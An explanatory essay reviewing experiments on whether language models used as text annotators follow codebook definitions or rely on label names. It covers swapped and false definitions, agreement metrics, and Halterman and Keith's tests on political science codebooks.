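# Whether Language Models Follow Annotation Guidelines Written for People

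## Annotation guidelines, and what following them would mean

An annotation guideline, which social scientists call a codebook, defines a set of categories and gives annotators rules and examples for assigning texts to them. Political scientists use codebooks to turn newspaper reports into counts of protests or assassinations, and social media companies use similar documents to label posts for training their moderation systems. Until a few years ago the annotators were people, but many projects now give the work to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These projects usually paste the guideline into the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. According to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), the codebook becomes the main means of controlling quality once models do the labelling.

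That can only be true if the model's labels depend on the codebook's contents. They may not, because the model has already learned strong associations with words like "riot" and "hate speech" in training, and it could produce much the same labels from those words alone.

### What a guideline contains

Codebooks vary a good deal in layout, but most have the same parts. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) rearranges three political science codebooks into a common format. Each category has a label name, which is the exact word or phrase the annotator must return, and a definition, generally one sentence long. Next come clarifications that add cases to the category or exclude them. The format also allows optional examples of texts that do and do not belong in the category, with the reason for each.

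The entry for RIOT comes from BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan. BFRS defines a riot as a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups, or a single informally assembled crowd that becomes violent. None of the groups can be a state force, except when there are several clashes around one event. Students fighting the police therefore belong under a different label, VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. The positive example is a clash between two student organisations that left five people with bullet wounds. The negative example is an angry mob that beat up police officers after a raid on a gambling den.

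Any English speaker could guess most of the definition from the name, but hardly anyone would guess that a mob beating policemen is not a riot. The codebook departs from ordinary usage in its exclusions, so whether an annotator has followed it matters most there.

Human annotators learn from discussion and supervision as well as from the written guidelines. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, describes the normal routine, in which coders label a first batch of texts, discuss their disagreements, refine the guidelines and move on to the next batch. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records political gatherings in the United States, instructs coders in its *Coding Guidelines 2.0* to consult a supervisor when they are in doubt about an entry. Some of what coders learn in this way is never written down, as Tai and Li (2026) point out in *When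 F1 Is Not Enough*, so a model that receives only the written guidelines doesn't have it.

According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record which rule they relied on for each text, so the link between rule and label is lost. The paper mentions one exception, a project on antisemitism whose annotators had to specify the guideline that applied. The reference labels, the human labels against which researchers score a model, therefore show what annotators chose but almost never why.

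### From document to prompt

In Halterman and Keith's version, the prompt opens with an instruction to categorise news stories from Pakistan as an expert political scientist would, using only the labels provided. It then gives the twelve entries in full, which take about 1,600 words, followed by the news report and a reminder to write only the label name. A program takes the first valid label name in the output as the model's answer. Researchers call this zero-shot labelling, because the prompt has no labelled examples of the task beyond any in the codebook. They can also add demonstrations, which are more texts with their labels.

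Other researchers give the model less of the codebook. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, worked with 49 policy categories for sentences from party manifestos, and most of their codebook prompts for that task contained only the 30 entries most similar to the sentence in question. Most of the studies to be replicated in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had never published a codebook, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft one from each article, with a definition of at most ten words, and then checked every component against the article. A definition that short adds little to the label name. Studies that report giving a model the codebook can therefore be quite different experiments.

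All of them rest on an assumption that Törnberg states plainly: the codebook should tell a coder, "human or LLM", enough to label any text in the project, and coders who have read it should rarely disagree. This is a sound standard for writing codebooks, but users of language models tend to suppose also that a model given sufficient information has used it. A codebook could meet Törnberg's standard perfectly while the model based its labels on something else. Törnberg is more careful than many of the people who paste codebooks into prompts. He recommends separate instructions for people and for the model in most cases, and he calls for validating every prompt afresh against human labels. But that validation measures only how well the model agrees with the human coders, and doesn't show how it arrived at its labels.

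### Guidelines that bind and guidelines that ask for an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply one specified view regardless of their own, from descriptive ones, which invite annotators' own judgement and treat the spread of answers as data. A researcher studying how perceptions of toxicity differ between groups needs descriptive guidelines, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. The guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were prescriptive and ran to 300 pages. Following a guideline is demanding only when the guideline is prescriptive, as the political science codebooks are.

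To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They reported two measures of agreement, and the second needs a word of explanation. Two people who label at random will still agree fairly often, so a raw percentage makes annotators look better than they are. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

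κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose pairs agree on 80% of posts. If half of all labels are "hateful", Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If only a tenth of the labels are "hateful", Pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

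| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

In the first group, chance would have produced about 67% agreement, so 74% is poor. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the short definition had no detectable effect. Its readers agreed as little as the people asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little instruction tend to apply their own views, so people, like models, evidently fall back on what a term already means to them.

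The experiment is limited as evidence about following rules because it covers one task and one set of guidelines, and because twenty people can agree on labels that the guidelines do not support. Still, the posts were identical and the assignment was random, so the instructions must have caused the difference between the groups. We would want the same kind of evidence for a model. Even detailed guidelines leave gaps, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, and when no rule settles how to label a text, annotators have to use personal judgement because they have no guideline to follow.

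### One word, two definitions

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out political science's standard account of how a word becomes a category, which has four levels. The first is the background concept, which is all the meanings that people attach to a term such as "democracy". A researcher chooses among these meanings to form a systematized concept, a specific formulation that usually includes an explicit definition. From it the researcher derives indicators, which are procedures for scoring or classifying cases, and applies them to produce scores. In annotation, the codebook contains the systematized concept and the indicators, and the labels are the scores.

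On this account, a measurement is valid when its scores make sense as measures of the concept as precisely defined. Whether the researcher chose the best definition is a separate question. Adcock and Collier also warn against stopping at a one-sentence definition, since a concept needs a fuller account of what it means and entails. By that standard, a ten-word definition is probably too short.

Two definitions of the same background concept can differ widely, as they do for "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium records events whose explicit purpose is to express a grievance against a political target or support for one. It counts a rally for a candidate if the rally is free and open to the public. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in news reports, would not code that rally as a protest. *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) instructs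 coders to put any civilian action that symbolises support for the target actor in another category, possibly diplomatic cooperation.

Halterman and Keith used this contrast in their 2024 preprint. In the journal version (Halterman and Keith 2025), they replaced it with labour strikes, which CAMEO includes and the Consortium leaves out. Both contrasts match the codebooks, though the second has done so only since April 2023, when the Consortium stopped recording strikes. The Consortium also uses "protest" as shorthand for a broader class of gatherings, so an annotator who took the word literally would apply a narrower definition than the Consortium's.

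A language model used as an annotator can do little but apply the background concept if it receives only the word "protest". If it receives the full codebook, it may either apply the precise definition or ignore it and keep applying the background concept. Halterman and Keith regard both uses of the background concept as threats to validity, but the second is much harder to notice.

### Accuracy and adherence

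Accuracy and adherence are easy to confuse when evaluating a model's labels. Accuracy is how often the labels match the reference labels, whatever the reason. Adherence is how much the labels depend on the definitions in the prompt and change when those definitions change.

Researchers seldom report accuracy as a plain percentage, for a reason that Törnberg gives: if 90% of texts belong to one category, a model that puts every text there scores 90%. The common alternative is F1. Take 100 news reports of which 10 describe protests, and a model that marks 8 reports as protests and is right about 6 of them. Its precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

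F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The plain percentage for this model would be 94%, which makes it look better than it is, since a model that never answers "protest" would still get 90%, with an F1 of 0 for the category. For a codebook with many categories, researchers average the F1 scores, either treating all categories alike (macro F1) or weighting them by how common they are (weighted F1). F1 is a better measure than the plain percentage, but it still measures agreement with the reference labels. It cannot explain why the model disagrees with those labels, as Tai and Li stress, or why it agrees with them.

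A model can reach a correct label in several ways. Mishra and colleagues list three: using the definition, the model's prior associations with the label name, or patterns in the demonstrations. Tai and Li also mention surface cues, the simplest of which is word overlap between the text and the prompt. On most texts all of these lead to the same answer, so ordinary scoring cannot tell them apart.

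A report in Halterman and Keith's paper illustrates the difficulty. Shia schoolboys demonstrated for the release of a detained student, and scuffles and gunfire broke out when they met the Rangers, a paramilitary force, at a barricade. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labeled the report VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. That label fits the definition, but the model could also have chosen it from the plain English meaning of the label name, or because the word "demonstration" appears in the report. Although the prompt had asked for no other text, the model added an explanation that paraphrased the definition and ruled out a riot because the crowd had not clashed with another group. This is mildly encouraging, but the explanation came after the label, and a model can produce a fluent justification for a label regardless of how it chose it. Tai and Li treat such rationales as supplementary information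 at most.

An invented example shows precisely how accuracy differs from adherence. Two research teams label the same 100 news reports as protest or not, one using a wide definition that includes rallies in support of a politician and the other a narrow definition that excludes them. Ten of the reports describe such rallies, and the definitions agree on the other 90. Three models each label all the reports twice, once with each definition in the prompt. The researchers score each set of labels against those of the team whose definition was in the prompt.

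| Model | Accuracy, wide definition | Accuracy, narrow definition | Changed answers on the 10 rallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both definitions and calls every rally a protest | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Ignores both definitions and calls five of the ten rallies protests | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Follows whichever definition it receives, but mislabels nine of the other 90 reports | 91% | 91% | 10 |

Any model that gets the 90 uncontroversial reports right will score at least 90% under either definition, however it labels the rallies. The wide-definition team would choose the first model for its perfect score, although the definition contributed nothing to that score. The only model that applies the definitions comes last. A single team could not discover this from its accuracy figures, because the only evidence is whether the answers on the ten rallies change when the definition does.

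Real projects rarely have two sets of human labels for the same texts, and a random sample may contain very few texts that would get different labels under rival definitions. Experimenters therefore usually create the difference themselves by altering the prompt, for instance by hiding the label names or attaching a definition to the wrong label, as Halterman and Keith do in some of their behavioural tests. They then check whether the model's labels change.

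## Experiments with false and swapped definitions on general classification tasks

Early experiments of this kind, from 2022 and 2023, changed the demonstrations in a prompt but not the definitions. The models they tested are long out of date, but the experiments established how much a label name can matter. They also introduced two opposite ways of scoring that are easy to mix up.

### Label names in experiments from 2022 and 2023

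Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations of a task such as classifying sentiment or detecting hate speech. The researchers then replaced the labels on the demonstrations with random ones, so that an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification tasks, much less than expected if the models were learning the task from these pairs of texts and labels. Using random English words as the label names lowered scores more, by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the label from the text in the usual way.

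The models' performance therefore depended more on familiar label names than on correct pairs of examples and labels. Min and colleagues infer that a model has already learned to connect a favourable review with the word "positive", and that demonstrations mostly show it which labels are available and what format to use. They suggest that written instructions also bring out an ability the model already has rather than teach it a new task. If that were right, an unusual definition of RIOT would have little effect on a model. But this was only a hypothesis, and random labels are a fairly mild test, since with two categories about half of them are correct by chance. When every label was wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fell by nearly 10 points.

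In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) set a harsher test by reversing the labels on all the demonstrations. They still scored the models against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly adopted the reversal. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. The larger models could evidently set aside the ordinary meaning of a label name if the examples contradicted it.

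The same paper's results for instruction-trained models are less encouraging for annotation. With reversed labels, Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version further trained on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below chance. That training made the model better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it also made the model rely more on the existing meanings of labels. Most models that people now use as annotators have had some instruction training.

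Later studies disagree about how much model size matters. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn reversed labels at all. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned reversed labels on one group of tasks.

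The work above concerns examples. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, removed the examples and told the model which word to write for each category. A verbalizer is the mapping from categories to output words. For a favourable film review, they might tell the model to write "positive", an irrelevant word such as "foo", or "negative". They used nine datasets with two categories each.

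GPT-4 did almost as well with irrelevant words as with natural ones. Its average fell 15.7 points below the natural-word average when the words were reversed, and it scored no better than guessing when the reversed words were the datasets' own label names. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it used the word the instruction called for, so a low score here is a failure, although it was a success in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Since the largest models still did very well on sentiment with the names reversed, an average near chance implies scores far below chance on some other tasks. Asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 to reason step by step lifted them above chance but left a large gap. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to models that also accept images.

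Verbalizer manipulation still differs from applying a codebook, because the instruction changes the word the model must write for a category but not what belongs in the category. A favourable review belongs in the same category whichever word the model is told to write for it.

### Invented names and exchanged definitions

Fonseca and Cohen (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, altered the definitions themselves and used no demonstrations. In one task, models assigned 500 sentences from chemistry papers to five categories, such as background, method and conclusion. In the other, they assigned 540 sentences from company reports to six kinds of capital (financial, manufactured, intellectual, human, social and natural). Models may well have seen public datasets of scientific sentences in training, so Fonseca and Cohen had annotators create new labels for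 the company reports. Both samples contained equal numbers from each category, so random guessing would be correct about 20% of the time on the scientific task and 17% on the financial one.

They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), the open model Falcon-180B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received five versions of each guideline:

| Label names | Definitions | Result |
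|---|---|---|
| Real | Correct | Baseline |
| Real | None | Average accuracy lower by 3.7% (scientific) and 8.2% (financial), still well above chance |
| Invented words, such as "Snizzlewump" | Correct | The largest models roughly matched the baseline |
| Invented words | None | Open models guessed; GPT-3.5 declined to classify 58% of scientific and 51% of financial sentences |
| Real | Each taken from another category | Accuracy hardly changed for the two smaller Llama-2 models and fell for Llama-2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

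The large models could do the task from the definitions with meaningless names, and nearly as well from the names with no definitions. Only the swapped-label test, which exchanged the definitions between labels, made the name and the definition lead to different answers. Fonseca and Cohen scored this test against the original labels, so a model that follows the exchanged definitions loses the accuracy it would keep by ignoring them.

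They conclude that only models with at least 70 billion parameters had even a limited ability to work with counterfactual definitions. The evidence for this threshold is weak because it comes largely from Llama-2-70B. Falcon-180B, with more than twice as many parameters, behaved like the small models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its models.

The models followed swapped definitions only to a limited extent. Because accuracy can drop from confusion as well as from adherence to the definitions, Fonseca and Cohen also measured how often GPT-3.5's answers matched the definitions supplied. These scores averaged about 0.8 for the financial categories and 0.7 for the scientific ones when each definition appeared under its own category's name, but only about 0.3 and 0.2 when it appeared under another. The results varied widely between swaps. GPT-3.5 followed the definition of natural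 capital about 90% of the time when it appeared under "manufactured", but followed the definition of a result only 7% of the time when it appeared under "conclusion".

GPT-3.5 did respond to the definitions. As Fonseca and Cohen made more of the scientific definitions false, its accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.73. The correlation for Llama-2-7B was only −0.10. Although Llama-2-7B hardly used the definitions, its agreement with the human annotators of the company reports was acceptable. Its average kappa with them was 0.43, compared with 0.42 among the annotators themselves.

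The experiments probably make definitions look less useful than they can be. GPT-3.5 wrote the definitions from little more than the label names, and the researchers then edited them. They did this because the human guidelines were uneven, with examples in some places and references to outside material in others. But a definition that a language model writes from a label name will mostly restate the background concept. It won't contain anything like the BFRS rule that a mob attacking the police is not a riot, so removing the definition does little harm to performance.

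Fonseca and Cohen repeated the financial task with the definitions given to their human annotators. This is the closest their study comes to putting a real codebook in a prompt. The models tended to ignore these definitions and rely on what they already associated with the names being defined, and swapping the definitions had less effect than swapping the earlier ones. Agreement with the annotators nevertheless rose slightly, to 0.46 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.45 to 0.50 for GPT-4, so a researcher looking only at agreement would have concluded that the human guideline was working better.

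It is unclear why the human definitions influenced the models less than GPT-3.5's did. Several human definitions contain words from the original label. The one for manufactured capital begins with "Manufactured physical objects", and the one for intellectual capital mentions intellectual property. When definitions are swapped, these words still hint at the original label. But some of GPT-3.5's definitions also contain such words, such as "natural resources", so this can be only part of the explanation. The human definitions also follow a published reporting framework, which the models may have seen in training.

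### Every order of the definitions

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) extended the exchange of definitions to every possible order. With three labels, the definitions can be assigned in six ways, one correct and five wrong. They compared the score for the correct order with the average score for the wrong ones. This average is better evidence than one random exchange because GPT-3.5's behaviour depended so much on which two categories were exchanged.

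They used four datasets:

- e-SNLI, a general test of logical relations between sentences. The model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is "neutral".
- WellXplain, posts about mental health, sorted by the aspect of well-being they concern.
- HateXplain, posts to label as hate speech, offensive or normal.
- WiCE, claims to check against evidence.

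The models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and three much smaller open models: Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, and Phi-3 (3.8 billion).

Mohammadi and colleagues report scores as the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It measures how closely a model's labels track the reference labels, and its advantage over F1 is that it also gives credit for correct negative answers. For two categories, TP and TN stand for the positives and negatives that the model gets right, FP for its false alarms and FN for the cases it misses:

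MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Perfect labels get an MCC of 1, guessing gets about 0, and with two categories a model that is always wrong gets −1. In the earlier example of 100 news reports with 10 protests, a model marks 8 reports as protests and gets 6 right. TP is 6, FP is 2, FN is 4 and TN is 88, so MCC is (528 − 8) / √(8 × 10 × 90 × 92) ≈ 0.64.

The coefficient extends to more categories. If there are K of them, all equally common in the reference labels and in the model's answers, and A is the accuracy as a fraction, it reduces to

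MCC = (K × A − 1) / (K − 1)

With three categories, a model that gets everything wrong therefore scores −0.5 and not −1.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the score with correctly matched definitions and the second is the average over all the wrong orders.

| Model | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
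| Llama-3 8B | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 |

Several of these scores are so low that swapping the definitions could hardly reduce them. Mistral-7B scored close to chance on HateXplain even with the right definitions, so its result there doesn't show whether it follows them.

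### Which answers counted as correct

Mohammadi and colleagues draw two conflicting conclusions. They write in the abstract that models "often default to their internal representations", particularly on general tasks, but in discussing the table above they write that models facing a conflict "generally prioritize the explicit definitions". For GPT-4 on e-SNLI, these are opposite claims about the same two numbers.

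What a model's accuracy means after definitions are swapped depends on which labels the researchers counted as correct. Suppose the label "entailment" is given the definition of "neutral", and the model receives a neutral pair of sentences. A model that follows the definition answers "entailment". That answer is wrong if the researchers score against the original labels and right if they have remapped the labels to match the swap.

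With three equally common labels, a model that followed the swapped definitions perfectly would have a negative average MCC when scored against the original labels. Three of the five wrong orders exchange two definitions and leave one in place, so the model would be right on a third of the texts and its MCC would be 0. The other two orders move all three definitions, so the model would never be right and its MCC would be −0.5. The average over the five orders is (3 × 0 + 2 × −0.5) / 5 = −0.2.

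GPT-4 made some mistakes even with correct definitions, so its own figure for full adherence would be nearer 0.83 × −0.2 ≈ −0.17. If it ignored the definitions altogether it would stay at 0.83. Now let x be the share of answers that follow the swapped definitions, with the rest following the names:

0.83 × (1 − x) − 0.17 × x = 0.74

This gives x ≈ 0.09, or 0.91 if the labels were remapped for scoring. The paper does not explicitly state whether they were, so GPT-4 could have followed the swapped definitions in about 9% or about 91% of its answers.

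The paper contains strong indications that answers were scored against the original labels. In its opening example, the premise describes a doctor and an assistant looking through medical manuals, the hypothesis is that a doctor is studying, and the reference label is "neutral". When the definition of neutral was paired with "entailment", Llama-3 answered "entailment", which Mohammadi and colleagues describe as a misclassification. If the labels had been remapped, that answer would have been correct. They also treat a drop in score after a swap as a sign that models rely on the definitions. That inference makes sense only with the original labels, because a model that relied on the definitions would lose nothing if the labels were remapped.

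The results also suggest that the labels were not remapped. If they had been, Mistral-7B's 0.48 against 0.51 on e-SNLI would mean that a small model from 2023 followed scrambled definitions almost perfectly. But in Fonseca and Cohen's experiments, the small models almost entirely ignored exchanged definitions, and GPT-3.5 followed them only some of the time.

On this evidence, the scores were almost certainly computed against the original labels, and the abstract is right about e-SNLI. The mistake in the discussion was to treat any drop in score as a sign that the model had followed the definitions. GPT-4's score fell by only 0.09, but it would have fallen by about 1.0 if the model had followed them fully.

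For the specialised datasets, the same calculation gives about 30% for GPT-4 on HateXplain and about half on WellXplain. These are rough upper limits because the calculation counts all lost points as adherence, including those lost because the swap confused the model. Still, they are far higher than the e-SNLI figure, which supports Mohammadi and colleagues' view that definitions have more influence on specialised tasks. A plausible reason is that classifying the sentence relations in e-SNLI is a standard exercise in language research, and models have firm associations with the names of those relations.

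The e-SNLI test also has problems. The example about the doctor is weaker evidence of adherence than it seems, because Llama-3 also answered "entailment" for that pair when it had no definitions. It is debatable whether swapping definitions is a fair test of an annotator, and the standard e-SNLI definitions make the test needlessly strange because they contain the label names. "Neutral" applies "if neither entailment nor contradiction hold". Attached to the name "entailment", this definition would apply only to pairs that are not entailments. If the researchers permuted those definitions, a model could not have followed all of them consistently, and relying on the label names would have been sensible.

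Scores also vary considerably between experiments that should be alike. With correct definitions, Mistral-7B scored 0.51 on e-SNLI in the permutation experiment, 0.40 in a test of definition quality and 0.32 in a comparison of ways to present definitions. The wording may have differed, but this spread of 0.19 is far larger than the 0.03 Mistral-7B lost when the definitions were swapped. The tables give no margins of error. GPT-4's results were steadier, at 0.83, 0.83 and 0.80.

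### Plainly false definitions and slightly false ones

To test definition quality, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote new definitions at three levels of accuracy rather than swapping definitions between labels. For entailment, the correct definition requires the premise to guarantee the hypothesis, the slightly incorrect one requires only that the hypothesis is possibly true, and the incorrect one requires the premise and hypothesis to be opposites. The e-SNLI scores are below, with the score for no definitions taken from their separate comparison of prompts.

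| Model | Incorrect | Slightly incorrect | Correct | No definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Declined to answer | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

All four models did best with no definitions. Correct definitions halved Phi-3's score, and false ones lowered it by almost the same amount. The definitions affected its answers but did not determine them, so a change in a model's labels when a codebook is added to the prompt does not by itself show that the model is following the codebook. On the specialised datasets, correct definitions helped more often, though not reliably. They raised Llama-3's score from 0.14 to 0.23 on HateXplain and lowered it from 0.29 to 0.16 on WellXplain.

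GPT-4 refused to label e-SNLI with the incorrect definitions, and Mohammadi and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had detected a conflict between the definitions and what it had learned. It may have refused simply because no one could have applied the guideline, whether or not it detected anything false. The incorrect set defined both "entailment" and "neutral" as contradiction and "contradiction" as entailment, so no definition covered a neutral pair. The swapped definitions were just as false, but together they covered every case, and GPT-4 did answer when it received those. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also often declined in Fonseca and Cohen's experiment when the guideline consisted of invented words without definitions, possibly for the same reason.

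Both papers suggest that the refusals come from alignment training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but neither tested this. Such training can't be a sufficient explanation, because Llama-2's chat models had the same general kind and always chose one of the nonsense labels in Fonseca and Cohen's experiment. GPT-4 still answered when given incorrect definitions on the other three datasets, and its scores fell from 0.38 to 0.31 on WellXplain, from 0.44 to 0.31 on HateXplain and from 0.32 to 0.13 on WiCE.

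For someone using a model as an annotator, the results with slightly incorrect definitions are more worrying than refusals, because a refusal is visible. If "entailment" covers every hypothesis that is possibly true, it includes most neutral pairs, so a model that applied this definition would have lost many points against the reference labels. GPT-4 scored 0.83 both with these definitions and with the correct ones. This is better evidence that GPT-4 relied on the label names for e-SNLI than the permutation results are, because no definitions were swapped between labels and there is no doubt about which answers counted as correct.

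The test is also closer to real codebooks, which rarely reverse the ordinary meaning of a term, but the altered definitions were still wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues excluded cases where experts define the same term in different but legitimate ways, reasoning that the disagreement would make the results harder to interpret.

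## Seven tests on three political science codebooks

Most definitions in the experiments above were close to what their label names suggest. Political science codebooks contain more that a reader could not guess from the labels, and Halterman and Keith tested how well language models apply three of them. Their 2024 preprint and the heavily revised version in the journal *Political Analysis* differ in places, including on a result that is important for judging whether the model was using the codebook.

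### The codebooks, the texts and the models

| | BFRS | Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) | Manifesto Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Short summaries of news reports on political violence in Pakistan | News stories about protests in the United States | Sentences, or parts of sentences, from party manifestos |
| Categories | 12 | 8 | 142 |
| Codebook length | 1,614 words | 608 words | 3,910 words |
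| Typical (median) text | 28 words | 437 words | 16 words |
| Texts for training | 20,978 | 4,710 | 8,081 |
| Texts for evaluation | 4,495 | 1,009 | 1,732 |

Halterman and Keith simplified the data so that every text had exactly one correct label. For instance, the Consortium often assigns several event types to one story, so they kept only events with a single type and a single news source. They took the political sentences from 13 manifestos from English-speaking countries and also showed the model the preceding sentence, because some fragments made no sense alone.

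The BFRS codebook has about 134 words per category, including exclusions and worked examples, while the manifesto codebook has about 28. BFRS also defines a riot both more narrowly and more broadly than ordinary English does. It excludes crowds fighting the police, but it includes events that few people would call riots. One of its examples is an attack by rivals in a land dispute that killed a man and injured his brother, which counts as a riot because the motive was not political.

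The four models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters (Llama-8B), OLMo-7B and Mistral-NeMo-12B. Halterman and Keith chose them because anyone can download them and run them on a single consumer graphics card, which makes the results reproducible. With 7 to 12 billion parameters, the models were small even in 2024, and they are now old. Halterman and Keith expected newer models to score higher before long and thought the tests and datasets would be their lasting contribution.

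They gave each model the whole codebook at once instead of asking about one category at a time. A drone strike on a militant leader fits the BFRS definition of an assassination, but BFRS has a separate category for drone assassinations. A model given only the assassination definition could therefore mislabel the strike.

### A procedure in five stages

The tests belong to a procedure for researchers who are deciding whether to use a model as an annotator:

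- **Stage 0:** Write the codebook, put it in a consistent format, and decide how accurate the labels need to be. Halterman and Keith hoped for an F1 above 0.7.
- **Stage 1:** Run four cheap tests that need no human labels, and discard models that fail badly.
- **Stage 2:** Label a small set of texts by hand and measure how well the model does zero-shot.
- **Stage 3:** Study the errors with three further tests, by removing parts of the codebook, and by reading the model's answers.
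- **Stage 4:** If the labels still aren't good enough, fine-tune the model on human-labelled examples.

Researchers can go back a stage when a result points to a fault in the codebook. Halterman and Keith recommend the error analysis in stage 3 even for models with good scores.

### Four tests that need no human labels

Only BFRS came with positive and negative examples, so Halterman and Keith ran these four tests on that codebook alone.

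Test I checks whether the model's output contains a valid label. A model that fails either cannot follow basic instructions or cannot recall the list of labels.

Test II gives the model the codebook and then a verbatim definition from it instead of a news report, and the model has to return the matching label. Halterman and Keith treat failure as a sign that the model cannot retrieve parts of its prompt. Success is harder to interpret because several BFRS definitions contain the name of their label, so a model could label them correctly without using the codebook. The definition of RIOT begins "A riot is", and the definition of THREAT_OF_VIOLENCE contains "threat of violence".

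Test III does the same with the codebook's positive and negative examples. These are news reports, so the test is closer to the real task, but the prompt often contains the answer next to the example. In the example of the woman and son injured by unidentified attackers, the codebook states that the case is terrorism, not assassination, so the model only has to find that passage.

For Test IV, Halterman and Keith reversed the order of the categories in one version of the codebook and shuffled it in another. They counted how many labels stayed the same and calculated Fleiss' kappa across the original and the two reordered versions, as if three coders had labelled the reports. The order of the categories does not change what they mean, so an annotator who understood them would give the same labels each time.

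Three of the models did well on the first three tests. OLMo-7B did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it, and they also dropped Mistral-NeMo-12B because its results did not justify the extra computation. All four models were sensitive to the order of the categories. The paper shows the test results in bar charts without printed values, so readers can only estimate the size of these effects.

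In the first three tests, the models could find a passage in a 1,600-word codebook when the question repeated it, but in the fourth, their labels for real reports depended partly on the order of the categories. Two researchers could therefore get different datasets from the same codebook by ordering its categories differently. Halterman and Keith suggest that the models may not attend evenly to a long prompt. Sensitivity to order could also come from reports that fit two categories about equally well, where a small change in the prompt is enough to change the label, so it does not show that a model relies on label names.

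A model's success on one codebook is also a poor guide to its success on another. Mistral-7B returned valid labels for BFRS, but Halterman and Keith read 62 of its answers on the manifestos and found that 45% broke the instructions on labels. Some gave more than one label, and others used labels that are not in the codebook. For example, the model labeled a promise of immediate permanent residency for new spouses IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW_SPOUSES_POSITIVE, which it had evidently assembled from the words of the sentence.

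### Zero-shot scores and the format of the codebook

In stage 2, Halterman and Keith compared the two remaining models' labels with the reference labels, using each codebook both in its original form and in their own common format. The scores are weighted F1, and the last column shows the score for giving every text the most common label.

| Dataset | Codebook format | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Most common label |
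|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS | New | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| | Original | 0.55 | 0.44 | |
| CCC | New | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | Original | 0.48 | 0.51 | |
| Manifestos | New | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| | Original | 0.21 | 0.14 | |

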